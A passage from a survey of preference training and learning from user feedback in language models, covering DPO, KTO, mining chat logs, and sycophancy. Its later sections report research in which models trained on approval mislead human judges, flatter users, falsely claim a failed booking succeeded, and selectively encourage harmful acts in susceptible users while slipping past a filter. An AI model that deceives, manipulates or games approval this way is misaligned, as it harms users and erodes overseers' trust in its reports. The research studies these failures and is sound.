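Suppose the record contains a preference for "Neil Gaiman" over "fantasy", and c is 0.5. At the start π equals p, so both logarithms are 0 and the formula predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers "Neil Gaiman". If training doubles the probability of "Neil Gaiman" and halves that of "fantasy", the prediction rises to 67%. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could start producing nonsense.

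DPO learns from a fixed record, as the early translation systems did from their logs, and has a similar weakness. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Halving the probability of "Neil Gaiman" and cutting that of "fantasy" to an eighth would give the same loss as any other change that made their ratio four times as large. The lost probability would go to answers outside the record, which nobody has judged. The self-normalised objective for translation also let a policy score well while almost never producing the good output.

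DPO did well in its first tests, on models with up to six billion parameters. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The test on dialogue was weaker, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get an existing PPO model to do better than a base model with no preference training. They instead compared DPO with generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well.

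These results also suggest that a strong language model can improve substantially by learning from a fixed record, without a separate reward model or new answers.

### Back to single ratings

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, but users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate one answer at a time. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss for these single ratings. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

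Let u be the logarithm of π(y | x) / p(y | x), as in DPO. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss for each answer is

- λ₁ · [1 − σ(c · (u − z₀))] if the person called the answer good
- λ₂ · σ(c · (u − z₀)) if the person called it bad

Training raises u for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The reference point z₀ is the average KL divergence between the current and original policies across the prompts, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains. An answer therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this average. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. With 900 good and 100 bad, making λ₂ nine times as large as λ₁ gives both groups the same total weight.

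The loss also limits the influence of surprising labels, because its slope is steepest near z₀ and almost flat far from it. If someone mistakenly approves an answer that the policy has learned to strongly avoid, the label has little effect. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that contradict the current policy. This may be why *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* describes KTO as resistant to noise. But a correct label may also have little effect under KTO when the policy is badly wrong about the answer.

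KTO matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons in the KTO paper's experiments. This is further evidence that comparisons were not the main reason for RLHF's success. But KTO's loss can only reduce the influence of mistakes. If customers rate the product instead of its translated title, as some may have done at eBay, a model trained with KTO will learn from the wrong judgement.

### Fresh answers or a fixed record

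Researchers use "offline" for two kinds of preference training. In one, the policy learns only from stored answers. In the other, it generates new answers, but the reward model that scores them is not trained on any new human feedback.

| Training | New answers | New human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a stored dataset | No | No |
| "Offline" RLHF in Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | No |
| "Online" RLHF in Ziegler and colleagues, and the method of Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

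New human judgements seem to matter most when training changes the policy a lot. Ziegler and colleagues found no benefit from them for story style, where people chose the models trained with and without new judgements about equally often. For summaries, people preferred the model that received new judgements throughout training in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts (71% according to the study's introduction) and 65% on news. The size of the benefit is uncertain because training runs varied considerably and the researchers could not afford to repeat them with human labels.

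*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of new answers without any new human judgements. It compared two methods that used the same human preferences and the same loss, which is similar to DPO's. The offline method trained on the stored pairs of answers. The online method used those pairs to train a preference model, which then judged pairs of new answers from the current policy.

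The online method generally gave better results than the offline method on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the original model, and its best policies were also better. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. This was surprising because the online method had no extra information from people, and the researchers tried only one setting for it but many for the offline method.

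Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the wider variety of online answers nor the quality of the stored answers convincingly accounted for it, and larger policies did not remove it. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at identifying the preferred answer in a stored pair, but they wrote worse answers. Offline training improves how well a policy judges stored answers and only indirectly affects what it writes, while online training keeps correcting the answers the policy currently gives.

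One change that did help offline training was using stored answers that resembled those of the starting policy. This suggests that a log from the developer's own recent model should be more useful than one from a very different system. The study is limited because it used another preference model instead of human judges and did not use the strongest models of the time.

The 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues supports the same conclusion with newer models. They also found that the answers did not have to come from the latest version of the policy. Developers can therefore generate and judge answers in batches, much as Li and colleagues did with film questions in 2016, as long as they generate new batches before the policy changes too much.

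## Reading feedback from ordinary conversations with language models, 2023–2026

Most of the judgements used in preference training came from paid labellers, or from models trained on their choices. Once assistants had hundreds of millions of users, researchers had two reasons to return to user feedback. Conversations were accumulating at no extra cost, and, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in the Meta study *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, labellers who follow written guidelines may not share users' priorities. The feedback had also become easier to interpret. The self-feeding chatbot needed a specially trained network to detect an unhappy user, whereas a general language model can do this from a written instruction.

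Researchers outside the companies mostly use two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people test and compare models, and WildChat comes from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations with ChatGPT's models. Most of the conversations in both are with older models, and Liu and colleagues note in a 2025 study that no comparable logs are available for newer ones.

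### How often users comment on an answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 instances, asked for something the answer should have included in 24, pointed out a mistake and explained it in 18, pointed one out without explanation in 13, and thanked or praised the model in 9.

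Earlier annotators had found only 11 instances of feedback in 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot, although the bot had made 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more and converse more naturally. But the earlier users were crowdworkers making small talk, and they had less reason to insist on a good answer than someone who needs working code.

Estimates for WildChat vary widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort the messages, as Jin and colleagues had done. Liu and colleagues read every message in 34 conversations themselves.

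| Count | Method | Share of messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 with 18 written criteria | 6% |
| Peng and colleagues | A language model sorting 10,000 replies | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | A language model | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two or more people, reading whole conversations | 80–99%, depending on the turn |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from how they define feedback. If a user asks for a plot and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", one reader will see a new request and another a complaint about a missing label. Praise is rare in all the counts, at around 1% of messages in the three automatic ones.

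Language models also miss much of the feedback that people see. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' system, with its original instructions, marked 134 passages as feedback, and 58 of these matched the 101 that people found by hand. Liu and colleagues wrote better instructions for GPT-4o-mini, but when it had to label every turn of a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it marked was correct.

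### Imitating what users liked

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their system on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, roughly 15 negative for every positive. They then trained three models to imitate about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models in 69–82% of comparisons.

Little of that gain came from the praise. The original models had not been trained to chat, so any conversations would have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen answers instead, GPT-4 picked its answers over the original model's 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. Training on complaints as well, using KTO, the method for single ratings, raised this to 79%. Customers' five-star ratings at eBay had been similarly unhelpful for choosing which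 translations to imitate.

Imitating successes worked far better in a game with a definite goal. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a person and a model looked at the same ten abstract shapes. The person described three to five of them, and the model had to select exactly those within 20 turns. A shape might look like a bat to one person and a lowercase "w" to another, so players often had to correct the model.

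The model first learned from 25 games between people. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of the original model read the players' messages and judged whether each move had been well received. It could interpret "good" or "deselect the last one" without understanding the shapes. The researchers then retrained the model on all the moves collected so far. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82% without any outside labels.

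The most successful method simply imitated the approved moves. Chen and colleagues also tried KTO and a version of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for approved moves and −0.1 for rejected ones. Learning from a rejected move a needs care, because the ordinary update is

−0.1 · ∇ log P(a | x) = −0.1 · ∇P(a | x) / P(a | x)

As the move becomes less likely, the denominator shrinks and the update can become enormous. The researchers multiplied the update by P(a | x)/p, the weight used in counterfactual learning, where p was the move's probability when the model made it. This gives −0.1 · ∇P(a | x)/p, whose denominator stays fixed.

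The game made learning from reactions unusually easy because players knew which shapes were right, saw every selection and could not finish until the model chose the right ones. A person asking a chatbot for medical or historical information often cannot check the answers this way.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Complaints are more common than praise, but they only show which answers to avoid. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply good ones. GPT-4 found signs of dissatisfaction in WildChat, summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction. Because some users wanted harmful content, the instructions also told GPT-4 to keep its answers safe. Pairing each new answer with the one that had drawn the complaint produced 20,281 preference pairs.

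The researchers trained three small models on the preferred answers, then on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts without user complaints, for which GPT-4 also wrote and judged the answers. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
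|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

Training on GPT-4's answers helped a great deal with either collection. The additional benefit of WildFeedback was small and inconsistent, and may have come from its more realistic prompts. To isolate the value of the complaints, the researchers would have had to train on answers that GPT-4 wrote to the same WildChat prompts without seeing the complaints.

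Liu and colleagues made this comparison by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either from the original request alone or with the user's criticism as well. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. They also trained the models on answers to randomly chosen requests, and used KTO to encourage answers that users had praised and discourage those they had criticised. The table shows the results with WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests. Higher scores are better on both.

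| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

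Using the criticism improved results on the short questions but made them considerably worse on the complex ones. Choosing requests that had led to complaints worked no better on WildBench than choosing at random. The stronger model's answers accounted for most of the improvement, as they probably did in WildFeedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that complex requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Their comparison of the new answers supports this. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the criticism above the one written without it 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the criticism, the figure was 48%. The criticism had therefore moved the answer towards what that particular user wanted, and often away from what the request asked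 for.

These results show that a complaint describes one person's needs at one point in a conversation, so it can be right for that person and still be a poor rule for everyone who asks the same question. Users also sometimes praised harmful answers, and the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

### Reward models built on reactions

Peng and colleagues used reactions from many users to train a reward model, which could then score new answers. A language model sorted replies in WildChat into rejection, correction, engaged follow-up and clear satisfaction, and discarded ambiguous ones. That left about 186,000 rated answers. The reward model, WildReward, learned to predict the rating y, from 1 to 4, by answering three yes-or-no questions, and its score is the expected rating:

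R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The method treats the ratings as ordered, but training doesn't assume they are equally far apart. The scores can be compared across answers to different questions, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards.

On some tests, the reward model trained on users' reactions identified good answers about as well as models trained on conventional preference data. The larger version scored 69.7% on pairs of answers designed so that style and length are misleading (the best conventional model tested scored 62.8%). On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users gave better results, so collecting feedback from many users has an advantage over relying on a small group of labellers.

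Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels for 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data, and the effect was surprisingly large. In tests of the smaller version, the share of dangerous requests for which the model preferred a refusal rose from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, the correction also made the model favour refusals too much, as the share of harmless requests for which it preferred a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

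Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Training on pairs of answers prepared in advance raised the model's average score on six benchmarks only from 58.1 to 58.6. When the model generated new answers throughout training, the score reached 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model was used in the same way. Meta's BlenderBot 3x had also improved most when a reward model rated its messages. The advantage of generating new answers matches the earlier comparisons of online and offline preference training.

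Han and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, using the heart that users can attach to a message. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may arise because people who like the assistant both give more hearts and come back more often.

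Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% and treated the rest as negative. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Meta has not published the actual rates.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, with both scored by reward models trained on experts' labels. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts per version, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 increased hearts by 9.7% and 28%. If the starting rate was near the usual 0.1%, the larger increase would be about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

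The experiment shows that a developer can predict and increase a very rare reaction in a live service. It is weaker evidence about whether the answers improved, because people mostly gave hearts for companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and the model learned some unwelcome ways to get them. Filtering the training data barely reduced the reward model's bias against justified refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

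### Learning from edits

When someone edits a draft before using it, they show what they wanted much more precisely than a heart can. Corrections normally cost people extra effort, but users of a writing assistant edit the text anyway. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to learn from a request x, the assistant's draft y and the user's version y′:

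- Imitation: raise log π(y′ | x), as if y′ were an expert's answer.
- Preference: use DPO to make y′ more likely relative to y.
- Reward: train a model to predict how much users will edit a draft, then use reinforcement learning to reduce that amount.

Users may stop editing once a draft is good enough, so a model trained to imitate their edits can learn to stop there too. Preference training assumes only that the edited version is better. The reward method also uses the size of the edit, but its predictions may be too optimistic about unfamiliar drafts, as value estimates were in offline training on chat data. In their theoretical analysis, Misra and colleagues therefore assume the highest editing cost consistent with the data.

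Preference training depends on an assumption about how people edit. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user changes y into y′, and π\* is the best policy under the KL penalty, then

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

So if the best policy is four times as likely to write y′ as y, users must be four times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y. Under this assumption, the edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which DPO requires. A user who corrects a date but leaves a clumsy paragraph alone might not edit in these proportions.

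Because no method is best for every user, the researchers trained several policies and let the users' later edits decide among them. For each draft, the system chooses the policy with the lowest value of

C/N − α · √(log t / N)

where C is the total editing cost so far for that policy, N the number of times the system has used it, and t the number of drafts so far. The second term favours policies with little data. Suppose α is 5, one policy has averaged a cost of 20 over ten drafts, and another 22 over two. Their values are 17.5 and 16.4, so the system tries the second one again. This combination outperformed the individual methods in two writing tasks, including when the users' habits changed after training. A program simulated the users, though, so it remains to be seen how well real edits fit the theory.

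Tencent used programmers' real edits to improve a code-completion tool (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Echo*). When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer moves elsewhere. It treats whatever is then between those two passages as the correct answer to the original request. A language model cuts this text to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove unreliable examples. Training on the results raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. Performance kept improving with more data, and the gains carried over to users outside the company.

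This is plain imitation, and it probably works largely because of the setting. Programmers need their code to work, and the system uses the version they kept instead of their first reaction. In a chat, the last message often doesn't show whether the user got what they needed.

### Choosing which feedback to learn from

Several studies from 2026 try to separate general faults from personal wishes, a distinction missing from Liu and colleagues' training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on this correction would teach a model to give everyone vegan recipes. In their 2026 study, they therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to keep only feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

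Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, keep the personal feedback but train on it separately. Their system splits a message into single points and compares each with the original task. It labels a point "Fix" if every fully correct answer must satisfy it, as with a factual correction, and "Spec" if only some correct answers do, as when a user wants an explanation based on cooking. Unrelated, unclear or conflicting points are labelled "Null" and are not used to train the model.

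For the "Fix" points, the researchers use the model as its own teacher. Given the points, the original model calculates the probability of each possible next word at every position in the recorded answer. A trainable copy learns to produce the same probabilities without seeing the points. For example, a model that has read "that is a genre, not a writer" should give "fantasy" a much lower probability as the author of *Coraline*, and the copy learns to do the same without reading the correction. Unlike the networks trained by forward prediction, this model can already understand written feedback, so it uses the feedback as input.

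A second KL term keeps the copy close to the original model, which limits changes the feedback did not call for. A separate module learns from the "Spec" points. It takes the request and the new answer as input, and either leaves the answer unchanged or proposes a refinement. The vegan recipe would therefore affect only requests where that preference seems relevant. Li and colleagues report strong results on two collections of user feedback with several base models.

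A shopping assistant can also check people's comments against what they buy. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. In conversations that ended in a purchase, the assistant earned a reward of

1 / log₂(1 + k)

for ranking the purchased item in position k, and nothing if the item was not in its top ten. First place earned 1 and third place 0.5. The assistant then learned from complaints and comparisons in the conversation by acting as its own teacher, much like Li and colleagues' model. The researchers discarded messages in which the customer changed the subject or gave up, because these say little about what the assistant should have recommended. Learning from both sources improved recommendations and the helpfulness of replies in tests on the company's logs. Customers' behaviour had likewise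 been more useful than their star ratings at eBay.

### Models that keep learning at work

Small errors in reading feedback can build up if a model learns every night. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small language models through 127 simulated working lives of up to a year. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted.

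Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also trained a separate judge that received only the request and the user's reaction. An early version classified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after learning from such cases on the first night. The final version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with it performed similarly to those trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged themselves, because they had too few lessons, though most were still correct.

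The share of failed attempts among a model's lessons in the first two weeks predicted its final performance, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 lives. Keeping this share low is hardest for a weak model. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of successes and 3% of failures. If the model succeeds half the time, about 5% of its lessons will be failures. If it succeeds only a tenth of the time, 31% will be failures, even with the same judge.

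A system that learns from users' reactions cannot learn what the users don't know, even if it interprets every reaction correctly. In simulated customer service, customers saw the conversation but not whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. ELVIS, the telephone email system, had faced the same risk because it relied on callers' own reports.

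In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose users knew how well the work had gone but judged only one attempt at each task. They built 4,200 related office and research tasks in which an agent works with files and receives one score and one comment. The agent may learn from a single score that its report was poor, but it has no better report to learn from. Logs from deterministic translation systems had posed the same difficulty.

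The researchers solve this by saving a copy of the workspace and letting the agent retry the task when it is idle. The agent uses the user's feedback on the first attempt to write marking criteria, scores its new attempts by them, and learns to favour those that score above their average. It leaves the user's own score out of that average because the two scales may differ. Suppose the user gave the first attempt 0.4 and the agent gave three new ones 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Including the user's score would lower the average from 0.8 to 0.7, and the weakest new attempt would no longer count as below average.

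With two small models, this method improved performance more than learning from the single attempt or storing past experience as notes and examples. The gains carried over to tasks the agents had not seen. Using the user's comment as a reference also reduced mistakes in choosing among the new attempts. A program with detailed marking criteria played the user, so its judgements were much better informed than those of a customer who sees only a polite reply.

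## What happens when a model is trained to win users' approval

In Kongsilp's simulated customer service, customers thanked an agent for changes it had not made. Learning from such thanks teaches an agent to sound successful. Something similar could happen to any model that developers train on users' approval. The model may become sycophantic, meaning that it pleases people at the expense of what is true or good for them. The argument has four steps:

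1. Approval is only a proxy for benefit, because an answer can please someone without helping them.
2. Training favours whatever earns approval, so it will find answers that please without helping.
3. Users often can't tell these answers from good ones, so their feedback does not correct the problem.
4. Further training can therefore make the model worse while its ratings keep rising.

Most studies test only one or two of these steps.

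### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring how quality changes as training continues takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, either with PPO or by generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

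The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true reward followed these curves:

- Best of n answers: R = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values to show the effect, with α = 1 and an average reward of 0 for the original policy. The larger β represents a less accurate reward model.

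| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True reward, β = 0.2 | True reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The peak comes at d = α/(2β), which means choosing from about 1,400 answers in the first case and 12 in the second. A developer who sees only the reward model's score cannot tell when training has passed the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

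Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Simple random errors cannot explain the fall. If a score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, then

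expected true reward = score · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, and the true reward never falls. For it to fall, the reward model must make a different kind of error, such as consistently overrating flattery.

DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length, a common shortcut to high scores, did not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier studies for taking the reward model as given, and examines how far a policy can move with a given amount of preference data.

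### What a KL penalty prevents

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty of the right strength can therefore end training near the peak in true reward, but the developer needs some other measure of quality to find that strength.

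The penalty keeps out gibberish, but it does much less to stop the model from agreeing with a mistaken user, because such answers are ordinary language. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher. Under the best policy from the chat experiments, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of exp(1/c). Endorsements rise from 20% of answers to 29% at c = 2 and 65% at c = 0.5.

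Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule that endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/c) is higher for the original model's endorsements than for its corrections. A few endorsements with very high scores can therefore make endorsement more common, even if corrections score better on average.

They also measured how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. For each factual question where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

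### What people fail to notice

People judge a model's answers less accurately after it is trained with RLHF, according to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In 150 hours of human study, participants judged whether answers were correct, and the researchers checked their judgements against known solutions. After RLHF, the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24% in question answering and 18% in programming. The training used widely accepted reward signals, and nothing in it was designed to encourage deception.

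*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its responses more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again, but were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect. Repairing a conflict isn't always the right choice, but the experiment shows that people can prefer advice that makes them less considerate.

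Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Claude that might disempower users in ways they would regret. These were a small share of all conversations, but those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. The study allows that many people may really want to defer to an assistant, which could also explain the pattern.

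### Training for engagement at Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes how the company trained reward models in 2023 to predict users' behaviour. Without changing the bot, the company had it write four replies to each message and used a reward model to pick one. It tested three versions for 30 days on new users and compared them with the bot alone.

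| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, so a rise from 10% to 13% would count as 30%. Their margins of error are about 4.5 points. The signal that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Star ratings were less useful, partly because 84% were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance.

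Choosing among four replies is very mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 0.64, but it changed users' behaviour considerably. Chai did not measure whether users were better off. Higher retention does not show that they were, since people also expected to return to the sycophantic model that made them less willing to repair a conflict.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model became sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

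ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account does not compare the update with and without the ratings.

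The company's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its community forum).

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem:

- Automatic evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
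- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy.

OpenAI released the model because users in a trial responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Because the model had been trained on the same kind of approval, the trial was poorly suited to detect a model that had learned to please.

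By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This case comes closest to testing the whole argument, because real users liked a model that its developer soon judged to be worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings, because several things changed at once.

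### Manipulating the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if users' ratings were the only reward. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users. In each round, the highest-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these conversations with KTO, then had it talk to new users.

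| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or event | Apparent success, although the booking tool always failed | Claim to have made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience if the user went ahead | Leave out the drawbacks |
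| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with susceptible users in the minority. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the most reward because the other users would have rated harmful answers poorly.

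The model could learn to tell susceptible users from others even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

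The researchers tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data to the training had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the mixture. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved badly often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about its success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter often failed to detect this manipulation.

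Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no effect from the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy model much safer. These tests average results over ordinary prompts, so they miss behaviour that occurs only with a few users.

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but not how often it would in practice. The simulated users were much easier to exploit than most people, and the researchers designed the tasks so that honest answers would get lower ratings.

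### How much sycophancy comes from feedback

Models can also learn sycophancy before anyone rates their answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. The table shows the results as percentages averaged over the three models.

| Test | Text prediction only | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
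|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

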